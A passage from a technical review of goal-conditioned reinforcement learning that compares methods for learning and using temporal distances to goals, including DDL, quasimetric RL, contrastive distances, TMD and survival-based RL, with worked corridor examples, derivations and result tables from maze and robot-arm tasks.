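The method most similar to DDL is that of Venkattaramanujam and colleagues. Its distance averages the steps in both directions between two states, so it cannot represent a one-way door. It counts steps only until the first arrival, so lingering does not inflate it, but like DDL it uses only episodes that contain both states. When the agent's learned distance to the goal falls below a threshold, the agent receives a reward of 1 and the episode ends. On tasks where the goal was a position on the floor, this performed about as well as using a hand-coded straight-line distance.

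Because the distance is measured under the current policy, the zone that counts as "reached" grows as the agent improves. Suppose the threshold in the corridor is 3.5 steps and trips back take as long as trips out. While trips between cells 4 and 7 average 4 steps, an agent in cell 4 has not yet reached cell 7. Once practice brings the average down to 3, an agent in cell 4 gets the full reward and the episode ends, so it gets no practice at the last part of the journey. Venkattaramanujam and colleagues saw this growth in a maze with a simulated four-legged robot. To reduce it, they let the robot act at random for a while after each episode and trained the distance only on those steps. The zone grew much less because a random policy doesn't improve, but both versions performed similarly on the tasks.

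Savinov and colleagues trained the network on an easier task, classifying two images as close together or far apart. The training pairs came from the walks of a random agent in mazes built with the video game Doom. Pairs at most 20 steps apart were labeled close, pairs at least 100 steps apart were labeled far, and those in between were left out. They then gave the system a five-minute recording of a person wandering through a new maze. Each stored image became a point on a map, with links between consecutive images and between any two that the network classified as close. In one maze, adding the network's links cut the average route to the goal from 990 steps to 155. To travel, the system finds the shortest route on the map and picks a waypoint along it, and a second network steers the agent there. The system reached the goal in every trial in seven unfamiliar mazes, compared with 34% of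 trials for the best alternative, which had the same recordings.

A map like this builds long distances out of short ones, which step counts estimate best. But a single error can spoil a route. If the network wrongly predicts that two distant states are close, the shortest route will go through this false connection, called a "wormhole". The number of pairs that could go wrong grows with the square of the number of stored states. Eysenbach and colleagues trained several networks and combined their predictions, which raised success by 10 to 20% on goals at least 10 steps away.

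Eysenbach and colleagues also replaced the close-or-far judgement with an estimate of the shortest path, learned by Q-learning with a reward of −1 per step. Since an unreachable goal would have a value of minus infinity, their network predicts a probability for each number of steps up to a maximum, with the last bin covering that number or more. Each update adds one step to the prediction at the next state, as in Kaelbling's method. In a simulated house seen through panoramic images, the system reached about 90% of goals up to 20 steps away. Its distances were 22% better on a standard measure than those of Savinov and colleagues at predicting which goals the agent would reach. Eysenbach and colleagues attribute this to the earlier distances being based on a random agent, because the time a random walker takes to reach a goal is a poor guide to whether a trained policy will reach it.

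Florensa and colleagues built the distance into the structure of the Q-function. Their network maps each image to a point in an abstract space and predicts the point for the agent's next state. The Q-value is γ raised to the power of the straight-line distance between that predicted point and the goal's point. With γ = 0.9, a Q-value of 0.81 corresponds to a distance of 2. Hindsight relabelling supplied the goals, which were images from up to 32 steps later in the same episode. The resulting policies could move a point around a room and bring a simulated arm to a requested pose, having learned from images alone and with no other reward.

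Two groups had learned shortest-path distances from images by bootstrapping, whereas Hartikainen and colleagues found that bootstrapping failed on their valve task. These results may not conflict. Eysenbach and colleagues tested image goals at most 20 steps away, in a simulator that reported when the agent was within a metre of its goal. Without the probability bins, their system did worse than acting at random. Florensa and colleagues' agent had trouble with goals deep in the far arm of a U-shaped maze, and they suspected poor exploration was the cause. Bootstrapping from images was possible in 2019, but it required a more complex method than regression and had not yet proved reliable over long distances.

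## Turning a temporal distance into a reward

There are at least four ways to use an estimate of the number of steps to the goal, and they can lead to different behaviour. Let d(s) be the distance from state s to the current goal, and let s′ be the next state.

- The agent can act greedily, choosing whichever action leads to the smallest distance. This requires no reward and treats −d as the value function.
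- It can receive −d(s) at every step and learn to maximise the sum, as in DDL.
- It can receive the decrease in distance, d(s) − d(s′), so that progress pays immediately. Some later methods that learn from demonstrations use a version of this reward.
- It can receive an ordinary reward, such as −1 per step, plus a shaping bonus with −d as the potential. The bonus is d(s) − γd(s′).

The table compares the three rewards on four routes from cell 1 of the seven-cell corridor, using the correct distances and no discounting.

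| Route from cell 1 | Steps | −d at every step | Decrease in d | −1 per step plus shaping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Straight to the goal | 6 | −21 | 6 | 0 |
| One step back from cell 2, then on to the goal | 8 | −32 | 6 | −2 |
| One step back from cell 6, then on to the goal | 8 | −24 | 6 | −2 |
| Pushing against the end wall for ten steps | 10 | −60 | 0 | −10 |

A greedy agent takes the first route. That route is also the best when the reward is -d at every step, though the penalty for a detour then depends on where it happens. Two wasted steps reduce the total reward by 11 near the start but only 3 beside the goal. If the reward is instead the decrease in d at each step, it adds up to 6 on every route that reaches the goal, because each step back cancels a step forward, so the agent has no reason to prefer a shorter route. With shaping, the ordinary reward still determines the penalty for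 the two wasted steps, which is 2 wherever they happen.

A discount factor below 1 makes speed matter again when the agent receives the decrease. If S is the discounted sum of the distances along a route and d₀ is the distance at the start, the discounted decreases add up to

(d₀ − (1 − γ)S) / γ

A lower S means a higher total, so this reward and −d have the same best policies. But the differences between routes are much smaller under this reward. With γ = 0.99, the detour near the start raises the summed distance from 20.7 to 31.2, but it lowers the summed decrease only from 5.85 to 5.75, a difference that a learner with noisy estimates could easily miss.

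The choice also matters when the distance is wrong. Suppose the network predicts 0.1 steps for cell 1 instead of 6, and γ = 0.9. An agent that receives −d at every step gets a discounted total of −1.0 by pushing against the wall forever and −11.9 by walking to the goal, so it stays where it is. A greedy agent also stays. With −1 per step plus shaping, walking remains the best policy, because the shaping theorem holds for any potential. However, unlike DDL, the −1 reward requires a way to detect that the agent has reached the goal.

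### A short path that may fail

Hartikainen and colleagues use an example with two paths to explain why a DDL agent doesn't act greedily. The risky path leads to a state from which the agent reaches the goal with probability p and otherwise falls into a dead end. The safe path always reaches the goal in three steps. As in Akella's gamble, the dynamical distance excludes failed trips, so it is 2 along the risky path whether p is 0.99 or 0.01, and a greedy agent always takes that path.

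DDL instead adds up the distances of all the states the agent passes through. The starting state costs the same on both paths. After that, the risky path costs 1 for its middle state, while the safe path costs 2 + 1 = 3 for its two. An agent in the dead end also pays D, the network's predicted distance from there to the goal, at each of the H steps left in the episode. Without discounting, the risky path is better when

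1 + (1 − p)HD < 3, which means (1 − p)HD < 2

With 150 steps left, even D = 1 makes the safe path better unless the risky one succeeds more than 98.7% of the time. Summing therefore protects well against risky paths in a long episode if D is not close to zero.

But the agent never observes D. No trip leads from the dead end to the goal, and the only training pairs that start in the dead end also end there, so D is whatever the network outputs for a pair it has never seen. If the dead end looks like the goal, as when a part drops into a gap right beside its slot, D may be close to zero and the risky path may score higher than the safe one. The risky path also scores higher if the dead end terminates the episode, as a fall often does in simulated walking tasks. H is then 0, so the total penalty is 1 for the risky path and 3 for the safe path, however rarely the risky one succeeds.

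In an appendix, Hartikainen and colleagues argue that an agent with −d as its reward prefers safe actions. They write the total cost of a policy as the expected value of

Σ γᵗ (t + 1) c(sₜ)

where c is 1 in ordinary states and 0 in the goal and in terminal states. The factor t + 1 makes long trajectories expensive, so they conclude that the agent avoids the risk of one.

The argument does not work for the distance that Hartikainen and colleagues define. To derive the formula, they average the remaining cost over everything the policy might do next, including failures. A dynamical distance leaves out the failures, which is what caused the original problem. The formula also assigns no cost in the dead end, because that is a terminal state. In the two-path example without discounting, the risky path has a cost of 1 + 2 = 3 whether it succeeds or not, and the safe path has a cost of 1 + 2 + 3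 = 6, so under this formula the agent should take the risky path for any p. If c were 1 in the dead end and ten steps remained, the risky path would be better only when it succeeded more than 96% of the time. They also assume that the agent always reaches the goal fairly quickly, which rules out dead ends.

Research on planning, where the program already knows the possible outcomes of each action, offers clearer ways to handle dead ends. *A Theory of Goal-Oriented MDPs with Dead Ends* (Kolobov, Mausam and Weld, 2012) proposes one criterion for failures that can be given a finite penalty and another for failures that cannot. Someone travelling to a concert can use the ticket price as the penalty for missing it and minimise the total expected cost. Climbers on Everest cannot put a finite penalty on losing their lives, so they should first maximise the chance of success and only then minimise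 the expected cost. In the two-path example, if each step has a cost of 1 and failure adds 10, the risky path is better only when p is above 0.9. Under the climbers' criterion, the safe path is better unless p is exactly 1. The two criteria lead to the same plan once the penalty is high enough. In DDL, HD acts as the penalty, but nobody chooses its size.

Hindsight relabelling has a similar bias, because it learns from the states an agent happened to reach. Blier and Ollivier (2021), in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL*, show this with an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. Wherever the agent lands, relabelling treats the action as a good way to get there, so the agent learns to choose it every time. In an example from *USHER* (2022), a robot can take a shortcut through an area that has a 75% chance of stopping it. A robot trained with relabelling learns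 to take the shortcut and succeeds less often than one trained with ordinary Q-learning. This bias depends on chance outcomes. Blier and Ollivier prove that relabelling is unbiased if each action has only one possible outcome in a given state and the agent can reach every goal from every state.

### Shortest paths in a deterministic world

In a second appendix, Hartikainen and colleagues also prove a guarantee for a simplified version of DDL in deterministic worlds. This version alternates between measuring the current policy's distances exactly and finding the policy that is best when the reward is minus those distances. The new policy is never slower than the old one from any state. If the two are equally fast from every state, both already take the shortest path to the goal.

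Suppose a door opens in the corridor wall that lets the agent step from cell 2 to cell 6, but the old policy doesn't use it. Starting from cell 2, the summed distance is 5 + 4 + 3 + 2 + 1 = 15 for walking round and 5 + 1 = 6 for using the door, so the new policy uses the door. From cell 3, the shortest route is now back through cell 2, which takes three steps instead of four. But cell 2 still has its old distance of 5, so the summed distance for going back is 4 + 5 + 1 = 10, the same as for going on, and slightly more with any discounting. The agent learns to turn back from cell 3 only in the next round, when the distance for cell 2 has fallen to 2.

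The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the new policy is slower from some states, and let K be the smallest old distance among them. From one of these states at distance K, the distances along the old route count down from K to 1. The new route has more steps, but its summed distance cannot be higher, because the new policy is the best one for this reward. So at some step the new policy must be in a state with a smaller old distance than the old policy's state at the same step. That distance is below K, so the new policy is no slower than the old one from there. It therefore reaches the goal in fewer than K steps in total, which contradicts the assumption that it was slower.

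For the other half, suppose that a policy wastes steps from some states. From whichever of these states is closest to the goal, one better step leads to a state from which the policy already takes the shortest path. Taking that step lowers the summed distance, so the best policy for this reward must change at least one travel time.

The theorem assumes deterministic dynamics, exact distances for every state, a goal that the agent always reaches, and a fully optimised policy in each round. Hartikainen and colleagues' simulations had deterministic dynamics, but DDL uses an approximate distance and interleaves small updates to the distance and the policy. The proof also assumes a deterministic policy, while soft actor-critic keeps the policy partly random. Hartikainen and colleagues think the result can probably be extended to interleaved updates.

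The theorem is no reason to prefer summing distances to acting greedily on them, though. In the corridor with the door, a greedy agent makes the same two improvements in the same two rounds.

### The simulated valve

In practice, summing made a large difference. Hartikainen and colleagues compared four methods on a simulated version of the valve task, giving the agent either a short numerical description of the state or camera images.

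| Method | From the numerical state | From images |
|---|---|---|
| Regressed distance, summed as a reward (DDL) | Learned | Learned |
| Regressed distance, used greedily | Failed | Failed |
| Distance learned by bootstrapping, as in Q-learning | Failed | Failed |
| −1 per step with hindsight relabelling | Learned | Failed |

The second and third methods each change one part of DDL, and either change alone was enough to make it fail. The fourth shows that the task did not require a learned distance when the agent had a compact description of the state, which images do not provide. However, these results come from one task, and another bootstrapping method might have done better.

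The risky path cannot explain why greedy use failed here, because the simulation was deterministic. Hartikainen and colleagues say they do not fully understand why it failed. One possible explanation is that small errors in the network matter more to a greedy agent. If the goal is 100 steps away, a good action brings the agent to 99 and a bad one to perhaps 101, so an error of three steps can hide the difference. After 20 good actions the agent is at 80, and after 20 bad ones it is at about 120. That gap is too large for such errors to hide, and it shows up clearly in the summed distance.

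### Predicting whether the agent will arrive

A more direct remedy for the risky path is to predict the chance of arriving as well as the time it takes. Survival analysis, a branch of statistics, studies the time until an event such as a death or a machine failure. Nguimatsia Tiofack, Schramm and colleagues (2026), in *SVL*, apply it to reinforcement learning, with arrival at the goal as the event. "Survival" here means that the agent has not arrived yet. If T is the number of steps until the first arrival and the reward is −1 per step until then, the value of a state is

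V = −Σ γᵗ P(T > t)

This value is the negative of the discounted sum, over all future steps, of the probability that the agent has not yet arrived. If the agent never arrives, its arrival time T is infinite, so failures lower the value instead of being left out of the average.

In the two-path example, P(T > t) on the safe path is 1 for the first three terms and 0 after that. On the risky path, it is 1 for the first two terms and 1 − p for all later terms. The risky path has the smaller sum, and is therefore better, only when p is greater than γ. With γ = 0.99, it has to succeed more than 99% of the time. Never arriving counts as a distance of 1/(1 − γ), or 100 steps, so the discount factor sets this penalty, whereas in DDL it depends on whatever the network predicts.

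The network learns these probabilities through *hazards*. The hazard at a step is the probability that the agent arrives at that step if it has not arrived before. If the hazards for the first three steps are 0, 0.5 and 0.5, the probability that the agent has not arrived after three steps is 1 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. Training adjusts the hazards to make the recorded episodes as likely as possible. An episode that reached the goal at step 3 provides two examples of not arriving and one of arriving. An episode that ran out of time after step 3 provides three examples of not arriving, whereas DDL would learn nothing from it about that goal.

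This treatment assumes that the end of an episode is unrelated to the agent's chances of reaching the goal. This usually holds when a time limit ends the episode, but not when a fall does, because an agent that has fallen over will never reach the goal. Nguimatsia Tiofack and colleagues leave such failures to future work.

*Arrive and Survive* (Li, Duan and colleagues, 2026) addresses early failure in contrastive reinforcement learning. This method trains a network to distinguish states that the agent reached later in an episode from unrelated states, and uses the network's score as a value. Because the training examples come only from before a fall, a state just before the fall counts as much as one with a long episode ahead. Li and colleagues weight each example by 1 − γᴸ, where L is the number of steps before the failure. With γ = 0.99, the weight is 0.10 if the agent falls after 10 steps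 and 0.95 if it falls after 300. They also train a network to predict this weight, and lower the scores of actions that tend to end in early failure.

The only extra information this correction requires is whether an episode ended in failure. In nine of twelve simulated tasks with falls or hazards, the corrected agents spent considerably more time at the goal than the uncorrected ones. In the other three, they spent at least about as much.

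### Staying at the goal

Minimising the time to the first arrival can produce an agent that reaches its goal but doesn't stay there. In experiments in *Survival Reinforcement Learning* (Nguimatsia Tiofack, Le Hellard and colleagues, 2026), a simulated humanoid trained this way reached its goal in every episode but spent almost no time there, because it lunged at the target at full speed and fell over. A robot arm struck a cube so hard that the cube slid past its target. The value depends only on the first arrival, so nothing the agent does afterwards lowers it. DDL's reward is better in this respect if the episode continues, because an agent that overshoots is penalised again.

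Their solution, survival reinforcement learning, counts an agent as having reached the goal only once it has stayed there for several steps in a row. With a requirement of 32 steps, the humanoid slowed down as it approached and spent nearly 600 of the 1,000 steps in each episode at the goal. The number of steps needed depends on the task. In a separate test with smaller networks, a requirement of four steps made the robot arm much steadier, but the humanoid still almost always left the goal after reaching it when the requirement was eight. The method also worked well over long distances. In a maze with four times the usual dimensions, a simulated four-legged robot reached its goal more than 80% of the time, compared with less than 30% for contrastive reinforcement learning.

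*ChronoSRL* (Bohlinger and Peters, 2026) adds a learned temporal distance to this approach. Its network converts a state and an action into one vector and the goal into another. Training makes the straight-line distance between the two vectors proportional to the number of steps the agent took to reach the goal. If the agent did not reach a goal within 1,000 steps, or if the goal comes from another example in the batch, training pushes the vectors apart to a distance equivalent to at least 1,000 steps.

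They then explain why the agent should not simply follow this distance. Take two actions that lead to the goal in exactly 200 steps when they succeed, one in 90% of attempts and the other in 10%. Both have the same target distance, because only the successes supply a step count. If γ = 0.999 and a failure counts as an arrival after 1,000 steps, their values are

0.9 × 0.999²⁰⁰ + 0.1 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.77

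0.1 × 0.999²⁰⁰ + 0.9 × 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.41

ChronoSRL therefore bases the policy on two other predictions, which the network makes from the same lists of numbers. The first uses hazards to predict when the agent will arrive, if at all. The second predicts how likely the agent is to be at the goal at each future step, and its training target is zero after a fall. The policy maximises a weighted sum of the two resulting values, and the second value gets more weight when more episodes end in failure.

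Bohlinger and Peters tested this in four mazes with a simulated four-legged robot, the "ant". The table shows, for networks with eight layers, the percentage of episodes in which the ant reached its goal at least once.

| Maze | Contrastive RL | Contrastive RL with action sequences | Survival RL | ChronoSRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| U4 | 67 | 66 | 85 | 99 |
| Big | 81 | 92 | 88 | 98 |
| Hardest | 41 | 70 | 34 | 99 |
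| U5 | 39 | 56 | 50 | 99 |

The other methods kept their published settings, so some of the gap may come from differences in network design and in how training goals were sampled. All four methods trained for 100 million steps, fewer than earlier work had used for the hardest maze. ChronoSRL did poorly on two tasks in which an arm had to move an object, while contrastive reinforcement learning did much better. The object rarely moved early in training, so most relabelled goals were already satisfied and gave ChronoSRL no useful step counts.

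To find out which parts of ChronoSRL mattered, Bohlinger and Peters removed them one at a time. The next table shows how many of the 1,000 steps in each episode the agent spent at the goal, averaged over all of training.

| Version | Humanoid | Hardest maze | U4 maze |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 541 | 682 | 801 |
| No training of the distance | 508 | 647 | 800 |
| No prediction of time at the goal | 286 | 681 | 801 |
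| Policy follows the distance alone | 17 | 70 | 70 |

The agent that followed the distance alone hardly learned, but in the full method the distance ranked positions well by how near they were in time. In the hardest maze, its rank correlation with the number of steps the agent needed was 0.93, although the distances were several times too long. This test, like the one on the valve, examined greedy use of the distance, so it is not evidence against DDL's practice of penalizing the agent by the distance at every step.

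Removing the distance from ChronoSRL lowered its scores only slightly. Most of ChronoSRL's advantage came from its other changes, which include predicting time at the goal and choosing two actions at once. Adding the distance to ordinary survival reinforcement learning helped more, raising the average in the hardest maze from 143 steps to 335, but three of four training runs on the humanoid then failed.

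Like a dynamical distance, ChronoSRL's distance reflects the agent's current travel times, not the shortest possible ones.

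## Learning the shortest travel time from recorded experience

Suppose one recording shows an agent walking from cell 1 to cell 4 of the corridor, and another shows an agent walking from cell 4 to cell 7. No episode contains both cell 1 and cell 7, so DDL's regression has no label for that trip. Yet the two recordings together contain a route. By the triangle inequality,

d(1, 7) ≤ d(1, 4) + d(4, 7) = 3 + 3 = 6

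*Stitching* means joining pieces of different recordings into a route that none of them contains. It would help with two limitations of DDL, which needs recent data from the current policy and learns how long trips typically took instead of how short they could be. Going from cell 3 to cell 4 takes one time step under any policy, so old recordings stay useful. A shorter route made from other pieces can replace a detour in one recording. Most of this work concerns *offline* reinforcement learning, in which the agent learns only from a fixed set of recordings.

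### Distances that depend on direction

A *quasimetric* is a function d that satisfies three conditions for all states x, y and z:

- d(x, y) ≥ 0
- d(x, x) = 0
- d(x, z) ≤ d(x, y) + d(y, z)

An ordinary distance must also be the same in both directions, but travel times often differ. Suppose a one-way chute takes the corridor agent from cell 7 to cell 1 in one step, while the trip from 1 to 7 still takes 6. A symmetric distance uses the same number for both trips, and if that number is 1, the start appears to be one step from the goal.

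Optimal temporal distances are quasimetrics because the fastest route from x to z cannot be slower than the fastest route through y. Wang, Torralba and colleagues (2023) also prove the converse in *Optimal Goal-Reaching Reinforcement Learning via Quasimetric Learning*: every quasimetric gives the optimal distances in some environment, if the penalty for a step can vary. Restricting a network to quasimetrics therefore rules out only functions that could not be optimal distances. Travel times under a suboptimal policy may violate the triangle inequality.

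One common design, the metric residual network, turns each state into two lists of numbers. The distance from x to y is the straight-line distance between their first lists plus the largest increase in any entry of the second. For example, suppose the bottom of a hill has the lists (0) and (0), and the top has (1) and (4). The distance up is 1 + 4 = 5, and the distance down is 1 + 0 = 1 because no entry in the second list increases. The triangle inequality holds whatever the numbers are, so it holds throughout training.

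### Pulling states apart

A network that outputs 0 for every pair also obeys the triangle inequality, so something has to push the distances up. In quasimetric reinforcement learning (QRL), Wang and colleagues train the network to make the average distance between random pairs of states as large as possible, on condition that

d(s, s′) ≤ 1 for every recorded step from s to s′

They compare this to pulling apart two objects joined by several chains. The shortest chain goes taut first, and the distance between the objects is then the length of that chain.

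Each step in the recordings has a length of at most 1, so if a recorded route from s to g takes n steps, d(s, g) is at most n. This also holds for the shortest route, so the learned distance cannot exceed the shortest travel time. The true shortest times are themselves a quasimetric that meets every condition, and they reach this limit for all pairs at once. Maximising the average learned distance therefore produces those times, if moves are deterministic and the recordings cover all of them.

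With the two corridor recordings, the six recorded steps limit d(1, 7) to 6, and training pushes it up to 6. A detour in a recording doesn't raise this limit, because it adds steps without removing any. But nothing limits the return trip from cell 7 to cell 1, which neither recording shows, so its distance keeps growing. This growth is correct if the agent can't reach a state, but it is an error if the agent has just never tried to. Wang and colleagues reduce the growth by giving less weight to distances that are already large. They also impose the limit of 1 only on average over the recorded steps, which is weaker than the condition in the theorem.

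They tested QRL on MountainCar, where a simulated car must climb a hill. Gravity and momentum make travel times very different in the two directions. The recordings came from a car that acted at random. In the table, 100 is the score of an agent that plans with full knowledge of the dynamics.

| Method | Top of the hill | Nine other goals |
|---|---|---|
| QRL | 95.9 | 85.6 |
| QRL with a symmetric distance | 96.1 | 73.3 |
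| Q-learning with hindsight relabelling | 89.3 | 22.1 |
| The same, with a quasimetric network | 96.3 | 85.5 |
| Contrastive reinforcement learning | 83.9 | 53.8 |
| The same, with a quasimetric network | 83.9 | 72.3 |

Direction mattered for every goal except the hilltop. Most of the benefit here came from the quasimetric network, since Q-learning with the same kind of network did as well as QRL. Planning shortest routes through the recorded transitions alone scored only 75.9 on the nine goals, so the network also filled gaps between the recorded states.

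Q-learning with a quasimetric network was among the worst methods on simulated robot-arm tasks, where the agent could practise. Wang and colleagues attribute this to the separate policy that such tasks require. Q-learning then bootstraps from estimates of the current policy's travel times, which a quasimetric network may be unable to represent. QRL needed about a fifth as much data as contrastive reinforcement learning to learn to push an object.

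### Lucky jumps

The condition on recorded steps can make QRL underestimate distances when outcomes are random. Suppose cell 2 has a pad that sends the agent to cell 7 one time in ten and back to cell 1 otherwise. Once a recording contains one jump to cell 7, QRL has to keep the distance from cell 2 to cell 7 at 1 or less. An agent that relies on the pad needs 19 steps on average to get there, while walking takes five.

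Agents that choose their own waypoints can make a similar mistake, because a waypoint reached by luck looks as good as one reached reliably. *NFTR* (Bao, Lei and colleagues, 2026) gives each waypoint w a lower weight the larger its *triangle slack*, d(s, w) + d(w, g) − d(s, g). On the way from cell 3 to cell 7, cell 5 has a slack of 2 + 2 − 4 = 0, while cell 1 has a slack of 2 + 6 − 4 = 4. The slack measures detours, so it is only a proxy for luck. Most of the improvement in the paper's tests came from a different change, using a policy that can represent several separate waypoints instead of averaging them.

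### Telling true futures from random states

A better remedy is a distance that takes account of how often each outcome happens. Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Temporal Distances*, derive one from the scores that contrastive reinforcement learning gives to later states. To produce a true example of a later state, the program starts from a recorded state s and jumps ahead k steps, where k is random and has probability (1 − γ)γᵏ. Up to a constant, the ideal score for a state s and a goal g is

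f(s, g) = log [p(g | s) / p(g)]

where p(g | s) is the probability that a jump from s lands on g, and p(g) is the overall frequency of g among the landing states.

The probability of landing on a state is a poor guide to how near it is. Take γ = 0.9 and an agent that walks from cell 1 to cell 7 and stays there. A jump from cell 1 lands on cell 7 with probability 0.9⁶, or 0.53, because every jump of six or more steps ends there. It lands on cell 4 with probability 0.1 × 0.9³, or only 0.07, although cell 4 is nearer. Myers and colleagues correct for this by comparing the score with the goal's score for itself:

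d(s, g) = f(g, g) − f(s, g) = log [p(g | g) / p(g | s)]

p(g | g) is 1 for cell 7, because the agent stays there, and 0.1 for cell 4, because the agent leaves immediately. Dividing the results by −log γ gives the correct distances of 6 and 3 steps.

In general, if T is the number of steps until the first arrival, then p(g | s) = E[γᵀ] × p(g | g), and so

d(s, g) = −log E[γᵀ]

Because the time the agent spends at the goal cancels out, this distance measures only how soon the agent first reaches the goal. A Q-function that adds up rewards for every future step at the goal also depends on how long the agent stays there. The cancellation requires the goal to be a complete state, including the agent's speed. If the goal is only a position, the way the agent arrives affects how long it can stay, as with the humanoid that lunged at its target.

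*Dual Goal Representations* (Park, Mann and Levine, 2025) also defines temporal distance by first arrival, and uses it to describe goals to a policy. It represents each goal as the list of distances to it from every state, so cell 7 of the corridor is (6, 5, 4, 3, 2, 1, 0). Two images of the same situation with different backgrounds have the same list. In practice, the policy receives a learned summary of the list, which improved performance across 20 simulated tasks.

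When an agent never arrives, T is infinite and γᵀ is 0, so failures make the contrastive distance longer. The triangle inequality holds even when transitions are random. An agent can reach g from s by going through w, so E[γᵀ] for the whole trip is at least the product of its values for the two parts. Taking −log turns the product into a sum and reverses the inequality. In Akella's example of two forks and a trap, the average step count from the start to the goal was 2.67, more than the total of 2 through state A, which violates the triangle inequality. With γ = 0.9, the contrastive distances, converted to steps, satisfy it, at 5.4 for the whole trip and 7.6 + 7.6 = 15.2 through A.

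To build in the inequality, Myers and colleagues write the score as a term that depends only on the goal, minus a quasimetric distance. After training, they keep only the distance. On a synthetic navigation task where many goals required combining pieces of several recordings, their agent reached about 80% of goals, compared with about 50% for the best earlier method. In the largest maze of a standard test with a simulated four-legged robot, it succeeded 74.5% of the time with one of two sets of recordings, compared with 51.5% for QRL and 54.1% for contrastive reinforcement learning. All these agents used small networks.

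### Adding bootstrapping to observed futures

The contrastive distance still reflects the policy that made the recordings, and the triangle inequality can correct it only where a shorter route exists through another state. Suppose an agent moves back and forth at the start, visiting cells 1, 2, 1, 2, 3 and so on. It reaches cell 3 three steps after its first visit to cell 2 and one step after its second. With γ = 0.9, the distance from cell 2 to cell 3 is about 1.9 steps, and no route through another cell can reduce it to 1.

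Myers, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Offline Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning with Quasimetric Representations*, remove this excess with temporal metric distillation (TMD). They start from the contrastive distance and also measure distances from a state-action pair (s, a), meaning state s with action a already chosen. With distances in steps, training enforces two further conditions:

γ^d((s, a), g) = γ × E[γ^d(s′, g)]

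d(s, (s, a)) = 0

The first is a bootstrapped update, which sets the distance to the goal after choosing an action to one step plus a suitable average of the distances from the possible next states. The second treats choosing an action as taking no time. By the triangle inequality, d(s, g) then can't be larger than d((s, a), g) for any action, including the best one. Stepping forward from cell 2 leads to cell 3, so the distance from cell 2 to cell 3 falls to 1.

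The averaging also deals with the pad. If the agent walks after a failed jump, using the pad from cell 2 gives

0.9 × (0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.9⁶) ≈ 0.52

which corresponds to 6.2 steps, so walking is better at 5. Myers and colleagues prove that repeating these updates leads to the optimal distance, even with random outcomes, if the recordings include every action in every state. In practice, the network enforces the conditions only approximately, and designers have to choose how much weight to give them.

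One-step updates carry information slowly over long distances. Zheng, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Multistep Quasimetric Learning for Scalable Goal-conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use longer ones. They choose a waypoint w that the agent reached k steps after taking action a in state s, and train the distance towards

d((s, a), g) ← k + d(w, g)

In the two-recordings example, the waypoint for cell 1 can be cell 4, which gives a target of 3 + d(4, 7). One update then covers three cells, and the remaining distance comes from the second recording. The waypoint is the next state 20% of the time. Otherwise it is a randomly chosen later state, about 20 steps ahead on average when the recording is long enough.

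The drawback of this speed is that any detour within those k steps becomes part of the target. The theorem is therefore weaker than the one for TMD. It guarantees a policy at least as good as the one that made the recordings, but not necessarily the best one.

The longer updates were essential for a simulated humanoid in a giant maze, where the recordings showed only short pieces of routes. The agent succeeded 26.5% of the time with the mixture of waypoints, 1.7% of the time when every waypoint was 50 steps ahead, and never with one-step updates alone. TMD succeeded 6.3% of the time on the same task. Zheng and colleagues also built a "colossal" maze that takes a four-legged robot up to 4,000 steps to cross, and trained on recordings only four metres long. Their method succeeded 27.6% of the time, and no other method exceeded 0.5%.

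They also trained a real robot arm on recordings of single actions, such as putting one object on a plate. The test tasks required several actions in a row, and the arm was given only one image of the final arrangement as the goal. The table shows the number of successes in 15 attempts.

| Task | Multistep method | Best of three other methods |
|---|---|---|
| Move one object | 12 | 10 |
| Move two objects | 10 | 6 |
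| Move three objects | 4 | 1 |
| Move four objects | 2 | 0 |
| Open a drawer | 12 | 11 |
| Open a drawer and put an object inside | 5 | 1 |

Stitching clearly helped on the longer tasks, though the arm still failed most of them. In simulated manipulation from images, HIQL, which plans waypoints explicitly, often did much better than the multistep method. It solved 60.1% of one set of puzzles, while the multistep method solved 17.9%.

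### When observed futures beat bootstrapping

Myers and colleagues note that methods based on observed futures often perform better than bootstrapping, even though observed futures give only the travel times of the policy that made the recordings. Errors in bootstrapped estimates build up over long distances and can do more harm than learning the wrong policy's travel times. The table shows success rates from Myers and colleagues' tests of TMD. Contrastive reinforcement learning uses only observed futures, and the bootstrapping column gives the better of two standard methods.

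| Task | Recordings | Contrastive RL | Bootstrapping | QRL | TMD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, large maze | Long routes | 82.7 | 34.2 | 74.6 | 81.5 |
| Ant, giant maze, from images | Long routes | 47.2 | 1.0 | 0.1 | 40.1 |
| Ant, large maze | Short pieces | 10.8 | 18.5 | 18.4 | 37.3 |
| Humanoid, medium maze | Short pieces | 36.2 | 12.3 | 18.0 | 68.5 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | Exploration | 19.5 | 32.0 | 2.3 | 49.6 |
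| Point, maze with teleporters | Short pieces | 4.1 | 44.4 | 8.6 | 29.3 |
| Robot arm with several objects | Noisy actions | 1.2 | 26.4 | 9.1 | 19.6 |

Learning from observed futures worked much better than bootstrapping when the recordings covered long routes. When the agent had to join short pieces, bootstrapping worked better for the ant and observed futures worked better for the humanoid. Bootstrapping also worked better with teleporters and noisy recordings. QRL did poorly in both teleporter mazes, as its treatment of lucky jumps would suggest. TMD was often the best method, but in the point maze it did worse than ordinary bootstrapping and slightly worse than simple imitation, which succeeded 31.5% of the time.

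Results on MountainCar are similarly mixed. Q-learning trained only to reach the hilltop scored 98.7 on that goal, compared with 83.9 for contrastive reinforcement learning. On the nine other goals, contrastive reinforcement learning scored well above Q-learning with hindsight relabelling, but its scores varied widely between runs, so that lead is uncertain. None of these comparisons includes DDL's regression on step counts, a simpler way to learn from observed futures.

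### A reward based on the Wasserstein distance

Durugkar, Tec and colleagues, in *Adversarial Intrinsic Motivation for Reinforcement Learning* (2021), did test a regression similar to DDL's, as an alternative to their own learned reward. Their method, AIM, compares where the agent spends its time with the ideal of spending all of it at the goal. The *Wasserstein distance* between two distributions is the least work needed to turn one into the other, where work is the amount moved times how far it moves. AIM measures "how far" in expected steps to the first arrival under the current policy. Since everything has to move to the goal, the Wasserstein distance is

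W = Σ ρ(s) d(s, g)

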